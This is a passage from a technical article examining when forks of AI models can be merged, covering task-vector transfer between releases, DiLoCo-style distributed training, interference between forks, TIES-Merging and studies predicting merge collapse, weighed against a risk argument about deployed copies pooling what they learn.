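A company's AI models are often related without being exact copies of each other. The table applies the shared-base condition to six such pairs.

| Pair | Do they meet the condition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two chats with one model | Yes, but there is nothing to merge | The chats have different contexts and identical weights. |
| Two adapters trained on one checkpoint | Yes | Both adapters describe changes to the same fixed weights. |
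| Forks of two successive releases | It depends on how the company made the newer release | Further training of the older release keeps a common ancestor. A completely new training run does not. |
| A large model and a smaller one distilled from it | No | The smaller model has fewer weights, so the positions don't match. |
| A model and its quantised copy | Nearly | Quantising rounds the weights but leaves each one in its place. |
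| Two sizes in one model family | No | The models may share a name, a design and training data, but not a set of weights. |

Adapters trained on a shared base meet the condition, but they can still merge badly if their numbers are averaged directly. In the smallest possible case, an adapter changes one weight by *b* × *a*. One adapter might have *b* = 2 and *a* = 0.1, and another might have *b* = −2 and *a* = −0.1. Both raise the weight by 0.2. Averaging *b* and *a* separately gives 0 for each, so the merged adapter does nothing, while averaging the changes gives the correct 0.2. The networks (1, −1) and (−1, 1) had the same problem, because training can reach different sets of numbers that have the same effect. Multiplying out each adapter before merging avoids it.

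Quantising means storing weights with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning often changes weights so little that this rounding can erase the changes. In the toy network, rounding the weights to the nearest half turns the fork (1.2, −1) back into (1, −1). Engineers can avoid this by keeping the changes at full precision in a separate adapter.

The two failures in the table matter for companies that use a small, cheap model for routine work and a large one for difficult work. Forks of the small model can be merged with one another, and so can forks of the large model. But simple averaging cannot transfer what the small model's forks learn to the large model, and those forks may serve most of the customers.

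### Moving a fork's lessons to a new release

Of these cases, successive releases matter most in practice, because companies replace their models often. Patel even imagines a base model that changes every day. A fork might spend a year learning a law firm's work while the developer moves on to a new base. Unless developers can transfer what a fork has learned to the new base, that learning is lost with each release.

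The simplest method is to add the old task vector to the new release:

new fork ≈ new base + (old fork − old base)

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this with the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. Meta had fine-tuned each release to follow instructions. The researchers added the task vector from Llama 3.0's fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 as it was before any fine-tuning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 56.6% to 79.8%. Meta's own fine-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 86.5%.

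On harder competition problems, the transfer raised the score only from 19.3% to 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for Meta's own fine-tuned version of the newer release. But the vector came from the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, which scored just 28.8% on the same problems, so there was little more to transfer. On all six tests in the study, the new model either beat the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 or came within 1.3 points of it. The transfer preserved almost all of what the older model had gained from fine-tuning, but it was no substitute for Meta's better fine-tuning of the newer release.

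A second experiment comes closer to premise 4, because it added a skill to a new release that had already been through its own fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.0 separately on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, then added each task vector to the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in Turkish, the score rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the old Turkish fork. Malagasy rose from 27.6% to 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Sinhala fell slightly, from 33.0% to 32.3%, but Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the old Sinhala fork.

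The Llama experiments don't show how much a base can change before old task vectors stop working. To find out, the researchers used five checkpoints from a single training run of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. Three came from the long first stage of training on general web text, and two from a short second stage with better data and more science and maths. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same maths examples and added the resulting task vectors to the other checkpoints. The table shows what happened to the last checkpoint, saved 12,000 steps into the second stage.

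| Task vector added to the last checkpoint | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From step 300,000 of the first stage | 19.6% |
| From step 600,000 of the first stage | 17.3% |
| From step 929,000, the end of the first stage | 70.3% |
| From step 6,000 of the second stage | 77.1% |
| From its own fine-tuning | 75.5% |

On the last checkpoint, lessons from the nearest checkpoint worked slightly better than its own. Lessons from the two early checkpoints made it far worse at maths than it had been with no fine-tuning, even though they came from fine-tuning on maths. All five checkpoints belong to one training run, so common ancestry was not enough once the base had trained for several hundred thousand more steps. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models lie close together in a linearly connected region.

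The direction of transfer mattered as well as the distance. The last checkpoint gained almost five points from the vector made at the end of the first stage, but transfer in the opposite direction did not help. The earlier checkpoint scored 24.4% before the transfer and 24.0% after it, although its own fine-tuning took it to 60.4%. The researchers suggest that a model must already be fairly capable to use a task vector from another checkpoint. The experiment covers only one model and one subject, so the number of steps at which transfer failed here is weak evidence of when it would fail for a commercial chatbot.

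If a new release comes from a fresh training run, its hidden units may do different things from the units in the same positions in the old release. Reordering can help here too. In the toy example, the task vector (0.2, 0) from the base (−1, 1) had the wrong effect on (1, −1). Swapping the vector's entries gives (0, 0.2), and adding that to (1, −1) gives (1, −0.8), so negative inputs count for less, as intended. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues look for such reorderings in transformers in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025). They report moving fine-tuned skills to new image and text models without further training or data.

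Another method uses a little data from the task. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, calculate which direction each of the new model's weights should move to improve at the task. They then filter the old task vector, keeping only the changes that agree with those directions. They report that this works better than adding the whole vector or fine-tuning on a few examples. But the filter can only remove changes, not move them to the right weights. In the toy example, it would block the harmful (0.2, 0) and leave nothing in its place.

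Developers can also prepare for a new release. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes a way of training adapters on an old version of a model so that they still work on the new version without more training. A company can also keep its releases closely related. Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are both based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A fork of Composer 2 and a fork of Composer 2.5 would therefore share Kimi K2.5 as an ancestor, although each would be further from Kimi K2.5 than from the Composer release it started with.

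## How far copies can diverge between merges

A fork can move further from its base with every step of training, and people who disagree about merging often assume very different distances. One example is an exchange on the forum LessWrong that began with *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024). In this post, a writer called devrandom argued that the hardware needed to train a human-level AI could also run millions of instances of it. devrandom expected these instances to collaborate better than people do because their weights are identical, so any fine-tune would work for all of them.

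A sceptical commenter replied that this holds only if fine-tunes are *composable*, meaning that one model can take in many separate fine-tunes. Fine-tuning on one task slightly damages performance on others, though this hardly matters after a few light fine-tunes. But the commenter doubted that anyone could merge a million independently fine-tuned models into one model of the same size that did all million tasks equally well.

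Another commenter answered that AI developers compose fine-tunes all the time. When they train a large model on thousands of processors at once, each processor computes a weight change from its own batch of examples, and the system combines the changes. On this view, each change is a tiny fine-tune. Training still works even though some changes are slightly out of date when they arrive. The commenter wrote that anyone who accepts this has conceded the point, and that the only remaining question is how much efficiency is lost.

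The sceptic thought the defender of composability was using the word "task" differently. The batches in ordinary training come from one pool of data, while the sceptic meant jobs as different as predicting DNA sequences and predicting computer code. Models that specialised in such jobs would no longer have identical weights, so a fine-tune of one would not suit the others. The defender accepted that a protein model and a Python model might be unable to share updates, but said that copies within each family still could.

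Another argument in the thread is based on a storage limit that applies equally to merged models and to a single model that learns everything itself. A model with 7 billion weights of 32 bits each can hold at most 28 gigabytes of information, so once it is full, it must lose something to learn anything new.

The defender described copies that take one or a few training steps between merges, while the sceptic described copies that complete a whole fine-tune before merging. The two cases differ in the number of steps each copy takes alone before the next merge, which researchers write as *H*.

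### One step between merges

Training follows the *gradient*, which is the slope of the loss for each weight. In plain gradient descent, copy *i* starts from weights *w*, finds its gradient *g*ᵢ, and moves a small distance downhill:

*w*ᵢ = *w* − η·*g*ᵢ

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If *n* copies start from the same weights, take one step each on their own data and then average their weights, the result is

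(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n* = *w* − η·(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

The right side is a single step on the averaged gradient, which is what ordinary multi-machine training computes. Merging after one step therefore loses nothing compared with ordinary training, however different the copies' data are, so the defender is exactly right in this case.

The equality fails at the second step, because each copy then measures its gradient from a different place. Take a model with a single weight, θ, and two forks with these losses:

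loss of A = ½(θ − 1)²

loss of B = ½·9(θ + 1)²

Suppose fork A's data favour θ = 1, fork B's data favour θ = −1, and B's loss rises nine times as steeply. Both forks start at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. Their gradients are −1 and 9, so A moves to 0.1 and B moves to −0.9. Their average is −0.4, the same as after one step on the averaged gradient of 4. If the forks merge there and each take another step, their average reaches −0.6. If they take the second step without merging, A reaches 0.19 and B reaches −0.99, so their average stays at −0.4.

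Most language models are trained with a more complicated rule called AdamW, and the equality can then fail after just one step. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. This division breaks the equality. The running average of gradients alone would preserve it, because averaging that across copies gives the same result as averaging the gradients first. On its first step, AdamW moves a weight by about η whether the gradient is large or small. In the example, A would move to 0.1 and B to −0.1, for an average of 0, while one AdamW step on the averaged gradient would go to −0.1.

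Ordinary multi-machine training avoids this problem by averaging the gradients before AdamW uses them, so all the machines share one set of running averages. Copies that train separately each build up their own averages, and they scale their steps differently if their data differ.

### A whole fine-tune between merges

If a developer merges the two forks only after both have finished training, A ends at 1, B ends at −1, and their average is 0. The total loss there is ½ + 4½ = 5. The lowest possible total is 1.8, at θ = −0.8. Fork B alone has a total loss of 2, so the developer would do better to keep B than to merge the forks.

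The average fails because it counts the two forks equally, although B's loss is nine times as steep. Merging at every step corrects for this automatically, since a steeper loss produces a larger gradient and moves the shared weight further. Mismatched hidden units can't explain the damage, because both forks came from the same base and θ has the same role in each.

The table shows where the average settles if the forks train for *H* steps at a learning rate of 0.1, merge, and repeat this indefinitely.

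| Steps between merges (*H*) | Where θ settles | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −0.68 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −0.42 | 2.53 |
| 10 | −0.21 | 3.53 |
| 30 | −0.02 | 4.83 |
| Until both forks finish | 0 | 5.00 |

These figures are the limit after endless rounds of merging, so more rounds cannot improve them. With five steps between merges, the merged model is already worse than fork B alone.

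The number of steps matters only because it affects how far the forks move. With a learning rate of 0.01, ten steps between merges give a total loss of 1.83, almost as low as merging every step. The amount of conflict also matters, because if A and B were moving toward the same value of θ, averaging them would do no harm after any number of steps. The example therefore can't show what value of *H* is safe for a language model, whose forks might have few conflicts.

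### Federated averaging and DiLoCo

Between these extremes is a method from 2017 called federated averaging. It works in rounds:

1. A server sends the current weights to every worker, which is a machine or a group of machines.
2. Each worker trains its copy for *H* steps on its own data.
3. The server averages the workers' weight changes, adds the average to the weights it sent out, and starts the next round.

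Each worker's copy is a fork of the shared model, and the change in its weights is a task vector. Hinton's thousands of agents would be doing one round of training separately and then merging.

Douillard and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *DiLoCo* (2023), whose name is short for "distributed low-communication". Their workers train with AdamW. The server then treats the average change as if it were a gradient. If θ is the model at the start of a round and θ₁ to θ_M are the *M* workers' copies at the end of it, the server calculates

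Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / *M*

and gives Δ to a second optimiser, which makes the *outer* update. If that optimiser just subtracts Δ from θ, the new model is the plain average of the copies. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each outer update also continues partly in the direction of the previous ones. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, this gives much better models than averaging alone.

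*DiLoCo* puts the two sides of the LessWrong dispute on one scale. Without the momentum, the method becomes federated averaging. If it also has only one round, it becomes a model soup, the average of finished forks that Wortsman and colleagues tested.

Frequent merging also renews the shared base, so the copies only have to stay compatible for one round at a time. Frankle and colleagues found that most image networks that shared only their random starting weights ended up with high loss barriers between them. DiLoCo can still work from random starting weights, presumably because each merge makes the copies identical again before they drift that far apart.

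### Results from large training runs

In the most systematic test, Charles, Teston and colleagues (*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, 2025) trained language models from scratch with DiLoCo, merging every 30 steps, and compared them with models given ordinary multi-machine training on the same amount of text. The table gives the loss on held-out text for some of the models.

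| Model size | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

More workers meant a higher loss, but the increase shrank as the models grew. With eight workers, it fell from 3.9% for the smallest model to 1.1% for the model with 2.4 billion weights. That 1.1% is a difference of 0.025 in loss, less than a fifth of the improvement from increasing the model's size from 1.3 to 2.4 billion weights.

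DiLoCo with two workers beat ordinary training in the larger models, but probably not because of merging. DiLoCo with one worker has nothing to merge, and it beat ordinary training at every size because of the extra momentum. Splitting the training between two workers never lowered the loss compared with one-worker DiLoCo. It raised the loss slightly at 2.4 billion weights and made no measurable difference at 10 billion.

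Charles and colleagues also varied the number of steps between merges from 1 to 300. Merging every step gave the worst results. The one-step equality did not apply because the workers used AdamW with separate running averages and the server added its own momentum. Beyond one step, the loss rose as merges became rarer, but it rose more slowly in larger models. The researchers concluded that developers can merge large models quite infrequently.

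*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite trend for longer intervals. With 100 steps between merges, the methods it compares performed about equally well. Increasing the interval to 1,000 steps had little effect on a model with 160 million weights but made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion noticeably worse. The 160-million-weight model was trained on Wikipedia articles and the 600-million-weight model on a broad collection of web text, so size alone may not explain the difference. The two studies also tested different ranges of intervals, and larger models might tolerate 300 steps better than small ones but 1,000 steps worse.

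The timing of merges can matter as well as their number. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), eight workers trained copies of a model with 215 million weights for 50,000 steps. Standard DiLoCo merged the copies 100 times, once every 500 steps, and reached a loss of 2.802. Another schedule with the same number of merges reached a worse loss of 2.869.

Copies don't have to be perfectly synchronized either. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a central program merges whichever copies have sent their updates in time and gives more influence to those that have processed more text. Slow or broken machines catch up later. The Google team reports that the resulting models perform about as well as ordinarily trained ones. This supports the defender's remark that slightly outdated updates do not ruin training.

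The largest run of this kind over the internet produced a model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants with powerful hardware trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They earned rewards for their contributions and could join and leave as they liked. The previous largest such run was about seven times smaller, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method used in the larger run.

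The participants merged every 30 steps. To save bandwidth, each one sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 weight changes, rounded to low precision, and saved the rest for later rounds. A checking program tested some contributions on small samples of text to see whether they lowered the loss, and used the scores to choose which to merge. For most of the run, the server subtracted the average change without momentum. Apart from the compression and some rescaling, this is Hinton's averaging rule applied to a large model.

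On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model answered 67.1% of questions correctly. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on almost twice as much text, answered 65.6%. LLaMA-2-70B did better on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, by 84.3% to 80.6%. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differ in their data and training recipes, so these scores can't isolate any loss in performance from merging. They show that repeated averaging can produce a competent large model.

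With the batch size that Lidin and colleagues used, each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens between merges, roughly as much text as a hundred novels. Deployed copies might learn from a comparable amount. Cursor collects billions of tokens in each five-hour update cycle for its coding model. If it divided 2 billion of them among 170 forks, each fork would train on about as many tokens as a Covenant participant did between merges. The need to merge this often is therefore not an obvious obstacle for a developer who controls all the copies.

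A bigger difference between these experiments and deployment is the kind of data. The participants in the 72-billion-weight run drew their text from the same collection, and Charles and colleagues' workers all trained on parts of one large web collection. Each fork trained on different pages but roughly the same mixture of subjects. In terms of the two-fork example, nearly the same value of θ was best for all of them. Deployed copies would work for a hospital, a law firm or a games studio, and the risk argument depends on them learning different things.

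### Long stretches of unlike data

Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Task Vector Descent*, studied what happens when a model gets long runs of one kind of data. Their experiments train a single model on one subject after another, so they don't merge parallel forks. But after each run, they face a similar choice about how much of a task vector to keep. If a run takes the model from θ to θ + Δ, the next run starts from

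θ + λΔ

where λ = 1 keeps the whole change and λ = 0 discards it.

The two-fork example shows why keeping only part of each update can help. A model that alternately trains to completion on A's data and B's data jumps between 1 and −1, with total losses of 18 and 2. If it keeps half of each update (λ = ½), it eventually alternates between ⅓ and −⅓, with total losses of about 8.2 and 2.9. The average total loss falls from 10 to about 5.6.

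In the main experiment, the researchers continued training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten kinds of text. Each batch contained one kind, and *L* was the number of consecutive batches of that kind. They varied only the order of the examples. When *L* was 1, keeping the whole change from training worked best and almost matched training on fully mixed batches. For every *L* above 32, keeping part of the change worked better. At *L* = 512, keeping 60% of the change improved the model by 0.463 bits per token across the ten kinds of text, compared with 0.386 for keeping all of it. Using a learning rate 60% as high improved it by only 0.412, so smaller steps did not produce the same benefit.

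The pattern also appeared in tasks closer to what deployed copies might learn. A model with 3 billion weights learned four kinds of puzzle from worked solutions, in runs of 32 batches. It improved by an average of 30.4 percentage points across the puzzles when it kept every change in full, and by 41.5 points when it kept 40% of each change. In another test, a model adapted to six different style preferences, with a second model playing the user. Keeping 40% of the change worked best after four interactions in a row with one preference, while keeping 20% worked best after eight or sixteen.

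These results suggest that the longer a copy works on one kind of job, the less of its task vector can safely be merged into a shared model. They are only indirect evidence about merging, because each run began where the last one ended, so later runs could repair some of the damage. With parallel forks, that repair can't happen until after a merge. The models were also small. But even with this chance for repair, fully mixed data beat every version with separate runs when Baumann and colleagues trained a model from scratch, whatever value of λ they used.

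Baumann and colleagues also looked for when averaging along a straight line stops working. They fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on maths problems for a long time and found no pronounced loss barrier between it and its starting point. They then tested Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba against their Qwen2.5-Coder versions, which Alibaba made by giving the same models a very large amount of further training on code, and found severe barriers. Both cases met the shared-base condition but differed in how much training followed the split.

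### Forks that specialise for longer

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) directly measured how training time affects merging. They fine-tuned the image model CLIP on eight tasks and the language model T5 on seven. They saved forks after various numbers of steps, from 2 to 2,048, and merged forks that had trained for the same number of steps. The table shows the results when they merged by adding scaled task vectors, the method Ilharco and colleagues introduced.

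| Model | Steps of separate training | Forks' accuracy on their own tasks | Merged model's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 256 | 88.4% | 72.7% |
| CLIP | 2,048 | 90.0% | 69.8% |
| T5 | 256 | 78.2% | 73.7% |
| T5 | 2,048 | 81.9% | 70.1% |

In both cases, more training improved the forks but made the merged model worse. The same happened with larger versions of T5, with up to 3 billion weights. The decline was larger for merged adapters. CLIP adapters merged with TIES, a popular method, scored 66.9% after 128 training steps but 50.7% after 2,048, although the extra training made the adapters slightly better at their own tasks.

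Plain averaging of fully fine-tuned models was an exception, since longer training did not lower its accuracy. This may be because averaging eight forks keeps only an eighth of each fork's change, so larger changes partly make up for the dilution. But its best score with CLIP was 65.9%, well below the other methods, and longer training did lower the accuracy of plain averaging with CLIP adapters.

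The researchers trace the problem to unusual examples. Forks learn the common patterns in their data early. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss in the image tasks, so later training consisted largely of memorising them. To confirm this, they trained many models with and without particular examples. Including a hard example affected a model's confidence about that example roughly twice as much at step 2,048 as at step 256, while including an easy one had almost no effect throughout. More than half of the examples that the forks classified correctly but the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%.

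Leaving out the hard examples did not help, however. Merged models did best when the forks had trained on all the data but stopped early. T5 forks that stopped once their progress levelled off, after 269 steps on average, produced a merged model with 74.0% accuracy. A developer who controls the training can easily stop it early. This remedy fits the risk argument less well, because a copy that has worked in one job for a year is valuable partly for the unusual cases it has learned to handle.

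The losses in these experiments are mostly a few points, so long training weakened merging without making it useless. But the experiments test the merged model on each fork's task separately. The fifth premise of the risk argument, that merging gives a capability no human group has, depends more on whether the merged model can combine what different forks know.

Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024), in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on maths problems and another on computer code, then tested the combined model on problems that require writing code to solve a maths question. The combined model's loss fell quickly at first, then gradually rose as the copies specialised further, even though both copies kept improving in their own subjects.

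Pari and colleagues trained only some of GPT-2's layers, ran both forks' versions of those layers side by side, and blended their outputs in a fixed proportion, which is not weight merging in the strict sense. The result still bears on premise 5 because the combination got worse even though blending outputs avoids some of the problems of averaging weights. As the forks specialised, their internal representations of the same text became less similar. Adding some general text to the fine-tuning to try to keep the forks compatible did not improve the merged model.

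A small network that chose how to mix the forks for each token did better than a fixed blend. Letting it also combine layers from different depths helped further, but the gains soon levelled off. Pari and colleagues conclude that researchers should design specialised models to exchange information through a shared format, much as people use language, instead of blending their internal signals.

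## Interference between forks of the same base

Merging two forks can damage what each one learned, even if they share a base. Researchers call this *interference*. It can be cancellation, dilution or accumulated disturbance, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Cancellation, dilution and disturbance

*Cancellation* happens when forks change the same weight in opposite directions. In the toy network with base (1, −1), suppose one fork raises *w*₁ by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2. The changes add up to zero, so the merged model is just the base, without what either fork learned. Scaling up the combined change doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero.

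*Dilution* comes from averaging. An average of *N* forks keeps 1/*N* of a change that only one fork made, but all of a change that every fork made.

| Forks in the average | What remains of a change one fork made | What remains of a change all forks made |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

These are shares of a change in weights, and a skill may not weaken in exact proportion. But a thousandth of a change will rarely have a noticeable effect. This is a problem for the risk argument, which depends on the merged model keeping lessons that only one copy learned.

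Repeated merging can partly make up for dilution. When a fork keeps encountering the same kind of case, its small updates to the shared model add up over successive merges. A case that only one fork encounters, and only once, contributes a single diluted update.

Adding task vectors at full strength avoids dilution but causes *accumulated disturbance*. A task vector contains the changes that encode what a fork learned, along with many that hardly affect the fork's own task but can interfere with another's. If each of *N* forks shifts a given weight by a random amount of typical size *s*, the shifts partly cancel out, but their sum still has a typical size of *s*√*N*. For 1,000 forks, that is about 32 times the disturbance from one.

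Adding the vectors at a lower strength λ reduces the disturbance to λ*s*√*N*, but keeps only a fraction λ of each lesson. To keep the disturbance as small as one fork's, a developer would have to set λ to 1/√*N*, which preserves 35% of each lesson with eight forks and 3% with 1,000. These figures assume the stray changes are independent. Merging real forks could preserve more of each lesson if their changes affect different parts of the network, or less if they all drift the same way.

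The right strength can be low even with two forks. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, two forks of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. They scaled the two task vectors to the same length, averaged them, and added different fractions of the average to the base.

| Fraction of the average added | Mean score on six tests | School maths problems solved |
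|---|---|---|
| None (the base itself) | 68.1% | 83.8% |
| 30% | 63.4% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 23.0% |
| 70% | 35.1% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 28.8% | 0.0% |

On its own, the maths fork solved 83.8% of the problems, and the code fork solved 82.4% of the same set. The full average of the two forks, which kept about half of each one's change, solved none of them. This fits the severe loss barriers that Baumann and colleagues found between Qwen2.5 models and their Coder versions.

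### TIES-Merging and later remedies

TIES-Merging, a method from 2023, was an early attempt to deal with conflicting changes. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, describe its steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, set the small changes to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the changes that remain. The sign of the total wins.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the winning sign, multiply the result by a chosen strength λ, and add it to the base.

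Suppose four forks change one weight by 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.01. The plain average is about 0.2. TIES trims the 0.01, elects the positive sign and averages 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.5.

TIES also reduces dilution. If one fork changes a weight by 0.6 and trimming removes the other three forks' changes, the average includes only the 0.6, which survives in full. For the fork that changed the weight by −0.2, the vote removes the change completely. With 1,000 forks, the vote would almost always remove a rare lesson's change to a weight that many forks have moved substantially in the opposite direction. TIES therefore protects a rare lesson only where few other forks have made large changes.

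Later methods differ in which changes they keep. DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, so if it deletes 90% of them, it multiplies the remainder by ten. DELLA is more likely to delete small changes than large ones. Lee and colleagues tried these methods on the maths and code pair, adding half of the merged change. TIES scored 61.1% on the six tests and DELLA 60.3%, compared with 49.5% for the plain average and 68% for the unmerged base. DARE scored 30.0%, and its enlarged update was almost three times as long as the plain average. With the full change added, TIES and DELLA also solved none of the maths problems.

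Other methods use examples to decide how much of each task vector to add. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) introduces one such method, LR-Merge, which adjusts an existing merge so that its answers better match those of the original forks. It needs no labelled answers, but it needs some inputs from every fork's task, which a developer with access to its copies' work would have. LR-Merge improved every type of merge they tried it on, generally by more when there were more tasks.

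Hidekel and Raviv's method depends on predicting how one fork's outputs will change when someone adds another fork's task vector. The prediction uses the slope of the outputs, meaning how strongly they respond to small changes in the weights. They measured this slope both at the fork receiving the change and at the shared base. In tests with CLIP image models, they scored the predictions by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Predictions using the slope at the fork scored 0.95, and those using the slope at the base scored 0.12.

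The gap appeared within the first 50 steps of fine-tuning, when the forks had moved about a fifth of their final distance from the base. Forks therefore soon respond to each other's changes differently from how the base would. In small trials with language models, the base's slope was less informative than the fork's but still somewhat useful.

### A score for predicting collapse

Engineers want to predict whether a merge will fail before they build and test it. Lee and colleagues measure interference at each weight as the variance of the forks' changes, which is the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. They split this variance into *cancellation*, where forks make changes of comparable size in opposite directions, and *dispersion*, which is the rest.

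| Two forks' changes to a weight | Average change | Interference | From cancellation | From dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dispersion includes the case where one fork changes a weight and the other does not. That change may hold knowledge that only one fork has, so a method that treats all interference as noise could delete the knowledge premise 4 depends on.

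Their score for a planned merge is

score = *c*·√(*I* / *K*)

where *K* is the number of forks, *I* is the interference averaged over the weights, and *c* is the fraction of the average that the engineer will add to the base. It estimates the disturbance under much the same assumption of random, independent changes as the √*N* calculation.

Lee and colleagues compared the score with the results of 22 merges from four model families. They called a merge destructive if it lost more than ten points on the six tests or became extremely bad at predicting text, and harmless if it lost no more than about a point. Seven merges were destructive and the other fifteen were harmless. At their chosen threshold, the score flagged five of the destructive merges and none of the harmless ones.

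They set the score's threshold using nine merges, then used it to predict the outcomes of fourteen others before testing them. Twelve predictions were correct, only three more than if they had predicted that every merge would be harmless. They correctly predicted three of the five destructive merges.

One of the misses was a merge of Qwen2.5-Coder with its own instruction-following version. These forks agree on most of their changes, so they interfere very little, but the merge still scored only 39.3%, compared with the base's 68.1%. Merging them moved the model roughly halfway from the base towards Coder, and it seems to have broken down between the two. Lee and colleagues also left the attention layers, which relate words to one another, at their base values, and this may have added to the damage.

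The size of the forks' changes alone correctly separated all 22 outcomes. The proportion of interference that came from cancellation was a misleading predictor. It was 72% in a harmless merge of eight lightly trained forks and about 1% in the destructive merge of the two Coder models. Lee and colleagues already knew the outcomes of these merges when they compared the measures, so size still needs to be tested on new merges. But the pattern suggests that opposing signs, the problem that TIES addresses, are not the main cause of collapse.

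### A Japanese fork and a biomedical fork

Lee and colleagues also followed one pair of forks of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights through training. They trained one copy on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the pair's score was 0.0007, well below the threshold of 0.0019. The merged model averaged 55.4% on the six tests, close to the base's 56.1%.

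Until then, the score had grown roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. At that rate, the pair would have crossed the threshold after about 7.5 billion tokens and reached the scores of the other flagged merges after about 36 billion. The researchers instead raised the learning rate fivefold and trained each fork on about another billion tokens. Each fork got better at predicting text in its own field, and the pair's score rose to 0.0052. As predicted, the merge was now destructive, at 35.8%.

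A billion tokens is about 85 times what each participant processed between merges in the 72-billion-weight training run over the internet. Collapse therefore looks avoidable for a developer that merges often and keeps learning rates moderate. But the result doesn't show that the merged model kept what the forks had learned. The six tests are in English and mostly unrelated to medicine, so the merge would also have looked harmless if the model had retained neither lesson.

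PRISM, the repair that Lee and colleagues propose, has the same problem. It averages the task vectors, then removes changes that are small compared with the forks' disagreement in the same layer and shrinks the others. On the maths and code pair, it changed only 0.1% of the weights it could have changed, and its update was 2.2% as long as the plain average. The repaired model scored 67.8% on the six tests, almost as high as the base model's score.

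On competition maths problems, however, the repaired model scored 30.2%, compared with 38.2% for the base and 53.6% for the maths fork. In coding, it scored below the base in one evaluation and slightly above it in another. Shrinking the whole average to the same length also prevented collapse. PRISM works largely by adding very little, which protects the base but combines little of what the forks learned.

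### Clashes between internal representations

The damage looks different when researchers compare a merged model with the forks instead of the base. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) made eight forks of each of eight language models, fine-tuning each fork on a different standard English task. They then merged each model's forks using five methods. The table gives the accuracy of some Qwen2.5 forks on their own tasks and of the models merged by plain averaging.

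| Task | 3 billion weights: fork → merged | 7 billion: fork → merged | 14 billion: fork → merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive (SST-2) | 95.4% → 93.7% | 96.0% → 94.5% | 97.1% → 95.1% |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 84.2% → 62.6% | 88.0% → 63.2% | 88.7% → 62.4% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 73.2% → 38.0% | 78.9% → 19.7% | 84.5% → 12.7% |

Each question in the pronoun task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The merged model scored 12.7%, which suggests that it reversed the answers or replied in the format of another task. Either fault could produce a score that low even if the model still had the relevant knowledge.

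Cao and colleagues also merged adapters for Mistral-7B in 25 random groups of eight. In about two-thirds of the groups, merging lowered the score on at least one task by more than 30% relative to the fork trained for that task. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its fork's score. The results depended heavily on which tasks were merged, with no statistically significant difference between merging methods.

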